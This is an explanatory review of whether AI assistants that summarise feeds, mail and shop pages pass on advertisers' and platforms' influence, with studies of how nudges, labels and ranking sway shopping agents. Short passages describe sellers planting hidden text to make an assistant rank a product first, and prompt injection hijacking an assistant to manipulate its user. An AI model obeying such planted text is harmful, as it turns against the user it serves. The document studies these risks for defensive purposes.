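# Do neutral AI assistants pass on the engagement and persuasion aims of third parties?

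## What a relaying assistant does and what is in dispute

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to carry out requests in ordinary language. Many assistants can now read and summarise web pages, social feeds and mailboxes, and take actions such as sending a reply or placing an order. Other people wrote the material they read, and companies with their own interests often decided which parts of it the assistant would find. The dispute is over whether the assistant should screen this material for the user. One view is that it should, because an assistant that merely passes material along also passes along the aims of the advertisers, platforms and persuaders who shaped it. The opposing view is that screening would start an arms race with the senders, or would make the company behind the assistant a gatekeeper, able to set terms because others must go through it to reach users.

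An assistant is *neutral*, or a relay, if it fetches, summarises or forwards third-party material without judging whose interest it serves. A *defensive* assistant flags, reorders, removes or answers such material to protect the user's goals.

### A morning digest

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant every morning to summarize her X feed, her inbox and an online shop's search results for laptops under $1,000. Nobody else has given the assistant instructions. The inbox contains a note from a colleague, an airline newsletter and a fundraising appeal with a midnight deadline. The search results start with a sponsored laptop and a notice that only two are left.

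Researchers know most about the feed, because X has published much of its code. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will react. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages in X's system. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Models then score each post by how the user is likely to engage with it. Filters remove posts that are old, already seen or unsafe, and the last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

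Engagement means measured reactions to content, such as clicks, replies and time spent. The trade outlet PPC Land lists fifteen reactions that X's model predicts, among them likes, reposts and profile clicks but also blocks and reports. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

The weights strongly affect how posts rank. In 2023, according to an analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If only likes and replies are counted, a pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. An irritating post with a 3% chance of each scores 0.03 + 0.81 = 0.84, so it goes higher in the feed although the user is far less likely to like it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X cut the figure for a reply from 13.5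 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

Engagement is a proxy for a user's reflective goals, meaning what she would endorse wanting after thinking about it, which are harder to measure. Platforms have long known that it can be a poor proxy. Around 2011–2012, YouTube replaced clicks with watch time as its main guide for recommendations. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) gives two explanations that can both be true: clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, and watch time converts more directly into advertising. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that engagement ranking on Twitter, now X, amplified posts hostile to political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes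 a newer study of 715 X users, in which posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. Both studies cover a single platform, and survey answers are only a rough guide to reflective goals.

The laptop search uses other measures. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, separates content-oriented recommenders, which optimize for clicks and watch time, from transaction-oriented ones, which optimize for purchases and revenue. The paper includes page layout, time-limited offers and buyers' own biases among the things shops use to raise sales. The inbox may involve no recommender, since the airline and the fundraiser wrote messages that they hoped would work.

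All of this is third-party optimisation, in which someone other than the user selects or shapes content to raise a measure such as clicks, viewing time, sales or agreement. It need not harm the user. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, model a platform as choosing the ordering of items that maximises λU + (1 − λ)V. Here U is the value of the ordering to the user, V is its value to whoever wants her attention, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the platform gives the user. *Pull* is the value she gets as a fraction of what she would get at λ = 1. *Push* is the value the other party gets as a fraction of what it would get at λ = 0. Both fractions can reach 1 when the two want the same thing, but one gains what the other loses when their aims are opposed. Push can benefit the user, as with an unsolicited email that she is glad to receive.

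Some influence is persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and some is manipulation, which works by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. If a shop has forty laptops in its warehouse, telling a customer there are "only two left" is manipulation. If it really has two, the case is less clear.

### What "neutral" could mean at each step

To produce the digest a user requested, the assistant retrieves material, selects from it, condenses it and presents the result. Sometimes it also acts on the result. At each of these steps, more than one policy could pass for neutral.

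To retrieve anything from X, the assistant has to open a particular feed. X offers an algorithmic feed and one limited to accounts the user follows, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to provide at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. Reading the default feed and reading the one the platform has shaped least both seem neutral, but they yield different posts. Either way, the assistant chooses from a candidate pool, a set of items that the platform has usually already narrowed. Even an assistant that its designers call a shield can leave this pool unchanged. The one in *InstructAgent* (Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reorders a platform's list to suit the user's written instructions, then checks that the new list contains the same items. Querying several shops at once, as Sun envisages, would widen the pool, but each shop would still rank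 its own answers to serve its own interests.

Suppose an assistant retrieves 200 posts for a digest with room for five. If it takes the top five, it keeps the platform's order. If it picks five at random, every post has an equal chance, but most of the selection will bore the user. If it picks the five most relevant to her, it needs a model of what interests her. That involves a kind of judgement, though not yet one about whose interest a post serves. The choice matters more when there are fewer places. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) observes that as more platforms take part, the number of candidates can easily grow faster than the number of positions a user can examine, and the assistant comes to steer her attention directly.

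A faithful summary can keep or drop the urgency of a third party's message. "The charity's appeal closes at midnight" and "a charity is asking for money" are both faithful to the same email, but only the first keeps the pressure to act quickly. Summarizing can also weaken a third party's influence without anyone intending it. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that language models can extract the information from a page and leave out the embedded advertising and branding, so a relaying assistant doesn't necessarily pass on everything.

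Presentation covers order, wording and attribution. The shop marks the first laptop as sponsored. An assistant that includes the laptop but omits the sponsored label leaves the user worse informed than the shop's own page would. An instruction to be brief could cause this omission.

When an assistant acts for a user, such as by buying a suitable machine, neutrality might mean following the instruction literally, but instructions leave details unspecified. In Sun's example, an assistant told to buy a reliable laptop for work picks the cheapest one with decent reviews, so whoever shaped the reviews has shaped the purchase. Sellers have reason to target the assistant itself. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes an "agent attention economy", in which services compete to be selected by software instead of clicked on by people. Generative engine optimisation is the practice of writing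 pages so that assistants are more likely to cite or recommend them. Sun expects people to delegate purchases much more readily than reading or watching, because the value of a film lies in seeing it. Having an assistant summarise a feed falls somewhere between the two.

### From relaying to arguing back

An assistant that judges whose interests the material serves can respond in several ways, which differ in how much the user still gets to decide.

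| Conduct | In the morning digest |
|---|---|
| Relay | The assistant reports the sponsored laptop, the stock notice and the midnight deadline as it finds them |
| Label the interest | It adds that the seller gains from the stock notice |
| Warn | It tells the user that the midnight deadline looks like a pressure tactic |
| Reorder | It moves the sponsored laptop below others that fit her request better |
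| Remove | It leaves the fundraising appeal out |
| Argue back | It sets evidence against a claim in the feed, or answers the seller for her |

The first two rows differ only slightly. An assistant is still relaying if it carries over a "sponsored" tag that the shop attached, but it goes beyond relaying if it works out an interest that nobody disclosed, which is often hard. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's published code depends on models, lists or settings that X did not release, so an outsider can seldom say why a given post appeared. Some designs leave warnings to a *warden*, a second model, separate from the assistant that wrote the digest, that watches a conversation and privately warns the user of suspected manipulation.

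Any course except relaying can produce a *false positive*, in which the assistant warns about or removes harmless or useful material. For example, the fundraising appeal might come from a charity that the user has supported for years.

*Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) imagined such assistants as "Attention Guardians", agents that would learn a person's values by talking with her and filter content on her behalf without needing records of her behaviour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposed reordering feeds instead, with controls that let users set how much weight each of a set of basic human values carries.

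### Whose assistant it is

Such courses protect the user only if the assistant acts in her interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) classifies intermediaries along three dimensions, each a matter of degree. An intermediary can be a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, or a go-between, who moves between the parties as a matchmaker does. It can advance the interests of the party it acts for, or those of someone else, including itself. And it can be neutral, passing on content regardless of what it is, or *constitutive*, determining what is possible between the parties.

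On this scheme today's platforms are constitutive, self-interested go-betweens. Kapoor and colleagues call an assistant that serves the platform company controlling it a *platform agent*, and one that serves only its user an *agent advocate*. They treat the two as ends of a continuum and want developers to move towards the advocate end. (*Push and Pull* uses the same words differently: its "agent" is the user and its "advocate" the advertiser.)

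The relay in the digest example does not fit neatly into one category. Like a representative, it takes orders only from the user, and it has no stake in which laptop she buys. But it cannot be a pure pipeline, because it picks five posts out of 200. Loyalty and neutrality are also separate. A perfectly loyal assistant may only relay content, and a platform agent may filter aggressively for the platform's benefit.

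A platform agent may also persuade on instruction, which a relay does not do. For example, if the laptop's manufacturer pays the assistant's developer, and the developer instructs the model to recommend that laptop, the influence begins in the assistant's instructions, not on the shop's page. Experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade people show how persuasive a model can be, but they do not measure *pass-through*, the share of a third party's influence on the user that remains after an assistant has handled the material. Measuring pass-through requires comparing people who see the original, people who see the assistant's version and people who see neither. If the shop's page raises the chance of buying the sponsored laptop by ten percentage points and the digest raises it by four, pass-through is 40%.

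A seller might hide text on a product page telling the assistant to rank the laptop first. This is a borderline case because the text is part of the source material, but it works only if the model treats it as an instruction.

### The conduit view and two objections

The case against mere relaying, or the conduit view, comes down to these steps:

1. Third parties select or shape much of the material that an assistant can retrieve, in order to raise measures of their own.
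2. Those measures sometimes come apart from the user's reflective goals.
3. Much of the resulting influence lies in which items are there and what they claim, so it does not depend on the layout, pictures or buttons of the original page.
4. A neutral assistant does not judge whose interest the material serves, so it does not single out this influence and remove it.
5. Retrieving, selecting and compressing do not remove most of it by accident.
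6. Therefore a substantial share of third parties' influence reaches the user through a neutral assistant.
7. An assistant that works for a user should reduce influence that she would reject on reflection, where it can do so at acceptable cost.
8. Therefore an assistant that works for a user should do more than relay.

The feed studies bear on the first two premises. Premises 3 and 5 are less secure. Sun expects visual persuasion to become much less effective once a platform answers an assistant through a data interface, and the loss of advertising in summaries also suggests that persuasion weakens when it passes through an assistant. Premise 7 is a claim about what assistants owe their users, so experiments alone will not settle it. Both objections allow someone to accept every step through step 6 and still reject the conclusion, on the ground that the burden of doing more is too great.

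According to the arms-race objection, senders adapt. Once assistants strip out pressure tactics, sellers write pages that get past the filter, developers respond, and everyone spends more while the user ends up no safer. The usual precedent is the ad blocker. Gamba and colleagues recount how publishers installed software to detect blockers, and how the volunteers who maintained the blocking lists wrote rules against the detectors. If the objection is right, a filter's benefit shrinks after release, and evading the filter costs less than repairing it. A filter that kept most of its benefit for years at an affordable cost would be evidence against the objection. Any comparison with assistants that only relay must also account for sellers who already tailor their pages to those assistants, since they do so whether or not anyone builds a filter.

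The gatekeeper objection is that whoever runs the filter decides what reaches the user, and may come to use that power to sell exemptions or favour its own products. Eyeo, the company behind the ad blocker Adblock Plus, began in 2011 to let through advertisements that met its criteria, and charged larger advertisers for this. Kapoor and colleagues concede that profit will also motivate the companies that build agent advocates. Paid exemptions, self-preference and users who cannot easily change the rules or leave would support the objection. It would be weaker if users could inspect and adjust their filters, and did in fact replace them. An assistant that only relays already has some of this power when it chooses five posts out of 200, so the evidence has to show how much more a defensive one gains.

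## Theory: why an accurate summary can keep the aims of whoever selected the content

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still serve much of a third party's aim. The third party's influence passes through the summary in three ways: selection, framing, and content written for the assistant itself.

Selection determines which items reach the assistant. Suppose a town plans a new bypass and residents post 1,000 comments about it, half for and half against. Angry opponents draw more replies, so the feed the assistant reads contains mostly their comments. The assistant's summary, "Most posts in your feed oppose the bypass", is accurate but gives the user a false impression of opinion in the town.

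Framing is the wording of an item and the choice of facts within it. A laptop's product page may give a battery life of "up to 18 hours", which the maker measured with the screen dimmed. An assistant that repeats the figure has summarised the page correctly.

Sellers and publishers can also write for the assistant. A shop might add questions such as "Which laptop is best for students?" to its page, with answers that a language model can easily quote. Few people visiting the page would read them, so they would influence users mainly through the assistant.

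Checking the summary against its source would not catch any of this, because in each case the two agree.

### Measuring what gets through

As a formula, pass-through is the shift in the user's choices when the assistant mediates, divided by the shift when she meets the source directly:

pass-through = (choice with assistant − choice with neither) ÷ (choice with source − choice with neither)

A result of 1 means the assistant passes on all of the influence, and 0 means it passes on none. The result can be negative, for example if the assistant's account of a sales tactic puts the user off a product she might otherwise have bought.

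In an invented example of how the routes combine, a shop's page raises the chance that a visitor buys a certain laptop by 10 percentage points: 4 because the laptop is listed first, 3 because of the wording, and 3 because of the pictures and a countdown clock. An assistant that relays the page with the same order, half the effect of the wording and none of the visuals passes on 5.5 points, or 55% of the page's effect. If the seller has also written text for assistants that adds another 5 points, the total is 10.5 points and pass-through is 105%. Real effects may not add up so neatly, but an assistant could pass on more influence than the original page exerts if it also picks up text written for assistants.

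The formula's ratio becomes unstable when the direct effect is close to zero. This will be common, because targeted advertisements have very low click-through rates, as Kapoor and colleagues note. The choice of comparison group also matters. If everyone in an experiment gets the same ten posts, whether in the original or in summary, the experiment can detect a change in framing but not the effect of selection. Measuring selection requires a group that gets different posts, such as a random sample or the most recent ones.

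### A worked example: ten posts out of a thousand

In an illustrative example, a platform has 1,000 posts and shows the ten with the highest predicted engagement. Each post also has a value to the user, which is how much she would want to see it on reflection. Predicted engagement and value both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is 0.2, so engaging posts tend to be slightly more valuable.

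The ten most engaging posts out of 1,000 average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean on engagement. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.2 between engagement and value to the user gives an expected value to her of 0.53 standard deviations above the mean. Summarising all ten accurately doesn't change that figure, because it doesn't change which posts she hears about.

Suppose the assistant now keeps only the three posts that are best for her. Engagement is so weakly related to value that the ten posts still vary in value almost as much as any ten posts would, with a standard deviation of about 0.98. The best three of ten random draws average about 1.07 standard deviations above the group's mean, so the three posts average 0.53 + (0.98 × 1.07), or about 1.6.

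If the assistant could instead choose the best three from all 1,000, they would average about 3.0 whatever the correlation, because the platform's ranking would not affect the choice.

| Correlation of engagement with value | All ten relayed | Best three of the ten | Best three of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.53 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

At −0.2, the platform's ten are worse than a random ten, which would average 0. Even a perfect filter can only raise them to about the level of an unfiltered feed at 0.2. At 0.8, a filter can add little, so relaying is a reasonable policy.

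Showing fewer posts explains none of the gain from filtering, because the platform's own top three posts average only 0.6 at a correlation of 0.2.

Two changes to the example have larger effects. First, if the assistant reads the top 200 posts by engagement instead of the top ten, the best three of those average about 2.7, so most of the loss disappears without access to the full 1,000. How far down the feed an assistant can read may therefore matter more than how the platform ranks it. Second, the example assumes that the assistant judges value perfectly. If its estimates instead have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, its three picks from all 1,000 average 1.5. With a correlation of 0.2, they average 0.6, no better than the platform's picks.

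### How closely engagement tracks what users want

The example depends on the correlation, which nobody has measured across everything a platform could show. The closest evidence compares engagement with *stated preferences*, meaning what people say they want to see.

Milli and colleagues took the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, scoring the answers 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The ranked tweets averaged 0.53 and the recent ones 0.51, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the ranked ones averaged lower than the recent ones, at 0.47 compared with 0.52 (−0.18 standard deviations).

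These results only partly support the conduit view. Users wanted most of what either feed showed them, and overall they slightly preferred the ranked one. But the advantage is tiny for a system that predicts ten kinds of engagement, and Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with it. The recent tweets were also a demanding comparison, because they came from accounts users had chosen. And the researchers collected no advertisements, where the interests of senders and users probably differ most.

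Rankings based on values depart further from engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model labelled the values that posts expressed, such as caring or achievement, and the researchers reordered 188 feeds by the weights that users had chosen. The new and old orders were almost unrelated. Their average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.06, so they agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts. With the bell curves of the worked example, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. The correlation across all posts could well be higher, because engagement ranking had already selected the posts in these feeds, and differences among posts that all scored highly carry less information. A user may also not want to read a post that expresses a value she cares about.

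Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The researchers asked them to build a feed for an invented persona, so that they would feel less tempted to give respectable answers. Participants rated the feeds they built as more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and their feeds had more reliable sources. They also included posts the persona would enjoy, rather than choosing by accuracy alone. Because the study left out people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, it cannot show how common this mismatch is.

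A defender of engagement ranking can reply that surveys are a worse measure than engagement. People may be embarrassed to admit what they enjoy, and may come back to a feed because it is good. Platforms also no longer rank by engagement alone. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on building feeds from goals that users write themselves, notes that some platforms ask users whether particular posts were worth their time and train models to predict the answers. If those predictions count for much in the ranking, the correlation could be well above 0.2.

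Stated preferences also have a drawback. When Milli and colleagues picked each user's ten favourites from the roughly twenty tweets in the survey, the result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. Nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely fixed this. An assistant that gave people what they said they wanted might show them less outrage but also less disagreement.

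Sometimes the user wants to see what the platform selected. A journalist may need to know what X is promoting today. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites earlier research in which some people wanted to see misinformation so that they could talk about it with friends and family who had seen it. Filtering the platform's selection would be a mistake in these cases. But the request "summarise my feed" does not by itself show that the user wants that selection, because the user may never have seen an alternative.

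### What a text digest leaves behind

A digest removes some of the features that keep people on a platform. It has no autoplay or endless scroll, and it arrives when the user asks for it instead of when a notification is most likely to draw her back.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user as having a deliberate side, which decides whether to use a service, and an impulsive side, which determines how long she stays. In one example, she opens a music service at work and chooses a calm song, and the service keeps playing songs until she steps in. The number of songs played measures her engagement, but not necessarily how well the music suits her work. A list of five summaries gives the impulsive side much less to continue with.

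Pass-through can therefore be low for one outcome and high for another. If a user spends 40 minutes a day on a feed and 4 minutes on the digest, pass-through for time spent is 10%. Yet if the digest covers the platform's ten posts in full, it passes on the whole effect of selection. The digest largely defeats the platform's aim of keeping her attention, but it preserves a side effect of pursuing that aim, the choice of posts she hears about. An advertiser or a campaigner loses less, because a purchase or a change of mind doesn't require 40 minutes of her time.

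In the same model, if the user's deliberate side always engages, the algorithm has no incentive to offer the content she would find more rewarding, so she has to steer it by engaging less often. An assistant that opens the feed every morning, whatever it contains, could weaken her ability to do this if the platform counts its visits as hers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues treat web pages and posts as bundles, which older search engines and feeds could reorder but not take apart. They argue that language models can extract the information and leave embedded advertising behind. This suggests that a summary will drop influence that sits in the packaging, such as a banner or a logo, but can keep influence that is part of the information, such as the "up to 18 hours" on the laptop page. Their argument is based on what models can do, and they did not measure what assistants do in practice.

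### Why a loyal messenger may not be enough

Economists use models of *Bayesian persuasion* to study the deliberate design of evidence. A sender commits in advance to a method of producing evidence. The receiver knows this method, draws the correct conclusions from the evidence and acts in her own interest.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 laptop models are reliable, and that a buyer will buy a model only if it is at least 50% likely to be reliable. Without evidence, she buys none. If a test passed only the reliable models, she would buy 30. But if the seller arranges a lenient test that passes all 30 reliable models and 30 of the 70 unreliable ones, half of the 60 models that pass are reliable. That just meets her threshold, so she buys all 60. Nobody has lied to her, and "this laptop passed its test" is an accurate summary.

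*Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) places one or more mediators between the sender and the receiver. A mediator can pass the evidence on, blur it or withhold it, but cannot add anything new. Mediators are assumed not to blur evidence without a reason, so one with no stake in the outcome passes everything on. The seller then still makes 60 sales, a pass-through of 100%. A single mediator with its own aims can lower the sender's best achievable payoff but cannot raise it.

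Under these conditions, a perfectly loyal assistant that can only pass on or withhold the seller's evidence still leaves the seller with 60 sales. A mediator passes evidence on intact if giving the receiver more precise beliefs never makes the outcome worse on average by the mediator's own standards. An assistant that wants only what is best for the buyer always meets this condition, because a buyer who uses evidence correctly cannot expect to lose by having more of it.

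The buyer would do better if the assistant could add evidence, such as results from an independent laboratory, or if it could move first. In the model, the assistant responds after the seller has settled on a test. If the assistant's developer could commit in advance to ignoring any test that passes unreliable laptops, the seller would do best to use an honest test and make 30 sales, because otherwise it would make none. Models of adaptation would be needed to study whether sellers would find a way round such a rule.

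The effect of mediators is harder to predict in longer chains. Arieli and colleagues describe a case where adding a second mediator restores the sender's ideal outcome. The first mediator would like to blur the message but refrains because the second would then blur it further, leaving the first worse off. Similarly, when one AI system summarises another's summary, the extra step need not weaken the original sender's influence.

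Unlike the buyer in the model, real buyers rarely know how lenient a test is, and a buyer who mistakes a lenient test for a strict one is easier to persuade.

### Choosing from the open web

If the main losses come from a narrow pool of content and from evidence that one party controls, the obvious remedy is to use other sources. In *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) propose replacing a platform's recommender with an assistant that gathers material from across the web and ranks it by goals the user has described in ordinary language. Someone who now checks X for new AI papers could instead receive a digest drawn from preprint servers, university repositories and specialist forums. The same assistant could follow her friends across several social networks.

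They aim to serve what they call *considered preferences*, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. The assistant would keep a record of what it had recently shown the user and a description of her considered preferences, which she could read and correct. It would then find candidate items and rank them using both. Because a language model can judge a post by reading it, the system would not need to track the clicks of millions of people. That would remove one of the advantages large platforms have over newcomers.

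The proposal aims for the right-hand column of the worked example's table, where the platform's ranking plays no part. Lazar and colleagues concede the most relevant difficulty, which is that something has to make the initial selection. No language model can read the whole web each morning, and searching it efficiently seems to require a central index, whose operator would then select the pool. They answer that small local models could draw up rough shortlists for stronger models to refine, and that even a single index would have less power than a platform because it would not control the rest of the service. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an index that ranked pages by popularity would bring back the correlation in a different form.

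The open web is also full of content that third parties have optimised for their own aims. Lazar and colleagues themselves list content farms built for search engines as a source of pollution in online information. Leaving the platform's feed reduces the platform's influence over which content the assistant sees, but it may expose the assistant to more material written for AI assistants to read.

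They discuss several other obstacles:

- Language models cost more to run than recommenders that engineers have refined for two decades. They expect falling prices to close most of the gap.
- Users may not want to explain and correct their preferences. The paper admits there is "no easy solution" beyond careful interface design.
- Models had not yet shown that they could represent one person's values stably over time, though early results with written preference profiles were encouraging.
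- No model was immune to *prompt injection*, in which text in a source acts as an instruction to the assistant. A hijacked assistant with a detailed profile of its user could manipulate her very effectively.
- Incumbent platforms may add language models to their existing systems and lobby against independent ones.

Lazar and colleagues think none of these is clearly fatal, and say the only decisive test is to build complete systems and evaluate them. The burden on users deserves more weight than they give it. They say themselves that only a small minority of users use the controls feeds already offer. If a user never corrects her assistant, it has to infer her preferences, most likely from her behaviour.

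Access may be the hardest obstacle. Lazar and colleagues suggest that a personal assistant could gather posts even from platforms that restrict automated access. But *Frontier AI Ethics* assumes that the major platforms would restrict assistants from browsing their sites for users, and describes social networks built on open protocols as the best prospects. If someone's friends post only on a closed platform, the assistant could still choose only from the posts that platform lets it see.

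## Experiments on assistants: does seller and publisher influence change what they choose and say?

Experiments are needed to measure how much influence sellers and publishers keep when an assistant reads a page for the user. Researchers can build a mock shop or a set of articles, change one feature at random, and record how the assistant's choice or answer changes. They randomize because popular products tend to have prominent positions, good ratings and endorsements together, so ordinary sales data cannot separate the effects of each. Most of the assistants in these experiments had no instructions to watch for sellers' interests, so they are reasonable stand-ins for a neutral assistant that relays what it reads. But the shopping experiments made the assistant pick a single product, whereas a digest would report several.

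### Position and labels on the page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock marketplace that displays eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy a good stapler, fitness watch or other item for a typical person who had stated no requirements. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, with random positions, tags, prices, ratings and review counts, and got 3,756 to 3,953 usable choices per model.

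All three models favoured the top row but differed on columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. Moving that product to the middle of the top row would make the model about five times as likely to pick it.

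The table gives the estimates for a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A notice that only a few were left had no clear effect on two of the models and put Gemini 2.5 Flash off slightly.

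The sponsored result counts against a simple version of the conduit view, because the models were less likely to choose a product when the page disclosed that it was sponsored. However, this estimate holds position fixed, and advertisers usually pay for position. By the same figures, a seller who pays to move from the bottom row to the top gains far more from the new position than it loses from the sponsored tag with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel out. The platform still has the most influence, since it sets the order and awards the endorsement.

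Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ranked text list and no images, and the effects of rank, sponsorship and endorsement persisted. This supports the third premise of the conduit view, that much of the influence does not depend on layout. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. When the instructions also told them to prioritize price, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the endorsement, though some position bias remained. The biases can also change without warning. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom one.

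### One added line of sales copy

Sellers have more control over wording than over position. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested wording with ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. They opened two product pages in separate browser tabs and asked the agent to put the better product in the cart. On some trials ABxLab added a line under one product's title, such as a claim that it was a best seller, a recommendation from a review site, a one-hour deadline or a buy-one-get-one-free offer. The team ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, 50 pairs of products and ten different lines.

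In ordinary pairs, where ratings and prices could differ, ratings had the most influence. A higher rating raised the chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in most models. The researchers then repeated the test with pairs that had the same rating, and again with pairs that had the same rating and price. The table shows how much an added line changed the chance of selection, in percentage points, averaged over the ten lines.

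| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested |

The added line influenced GPT-5 and o3, which reason at length before answering, much less when the products differed in ways the models could compare. It strongly influenced Claude Sonnet 4 whether or not the products differed in these ways.

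The human figure comes from 30 people who each made 50 choices. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. Their results for added lines are more mixed, since nine of the 17 models moved less than people did on ordinary pairs. The ratings results support the claim much better, because ratings moved people by only about five points. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) adds a peer-reviewed test that adapts a decision task first used with people.

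Following an added line can be reasonable. A recommendation from a respected reviewer is evidence of quality, and a free second item is worth money. The review-site recommendation was the most effective of the ten lines. Cherep and colleagues assigned the lines at random, so the recommendations contained no real information about these products, but the agents had no way to find that out. If an assistant trusts such claims, its reliability depends on the shop's willingness to police them.

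Users' instructions made a large difference. In a follow-up with six models, adding a sentence that said the user did not trust experts nearly removed the effect of expert recommendations. When the sentence instead said that the user valued expert recommendations highly, the models followed them almost every time, with little regard to price or rating. The assistants treated a mild preference almost as an absolute rule, so a seller who can guess a user's stated preference could gain a lot by appealing to it.

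### Whether more reasoning protects the assistant

If influence works on an assistant as it does on a hurried shopper, more deliberation should weaken it. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, using two nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer a choice without ruling out any option. One was a default, a product the shop had already selected. The other was information about which product had the highest customer satisfaction. Psychologists usually explain the effect of defaults by habit or inattention, whereas the satisfaction information works only if the chooser takes it in.

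The researchers ran 3,600 agents through a simulated grocery. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, which gave 21,600 choices. The agents used a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half of the agents ran with reasoning switched off and half with it set high. Each product in a pair carried the nudge equally often, so agents that ignored it would pick the nudged product 50% of the time.

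Agents kept the default 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% of the time with high reasoning. Compliance with the satisfaction claim instead rose from 96% to 98%. These changes varied widely by model. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of defaults from 84% to 48%, which removed the effect entirely, while the smaller Gemini model changed less. In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised compliance with the satisfaction claim from 91% to 99%.

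So reasoning did not make these agents generally harder to influence, but the study is weaker evidence that they chose badly. The prompt specified no budget or preferences, the two products in each category were close substitutes, and customer satisfaction is a sensible thing to consider. If an agent keeps a preselected carton of milk, the user loses nothing if the other carton is just as good. The experiment shows that whoever controls such details can decide almost every choice between similar products, but not how much worse the nudged product could be before an agent would reject it.

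### What a cue is worth in money

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications and add one sentence, the cue, to one of them. They then raise the price of the product with the cue until the model recommends it only half the time. That price increase is the cue's price-equivalent. Each product carries the cue equally often and appears first equally often. The main dataset has 113,472 trials on seven models, with six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines.

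Cues that seem equally strong when products cost the same can offset very different price increases. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always recommended the product with an added sentence, whether the sentence was a neutral fact or a claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen this best seller. The neutral sentence lost its advantage once the product cost 2% more, while the best-seller claim's advantage lasted until the product cost about 13% more, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

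| Cue on headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Few left in stock | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
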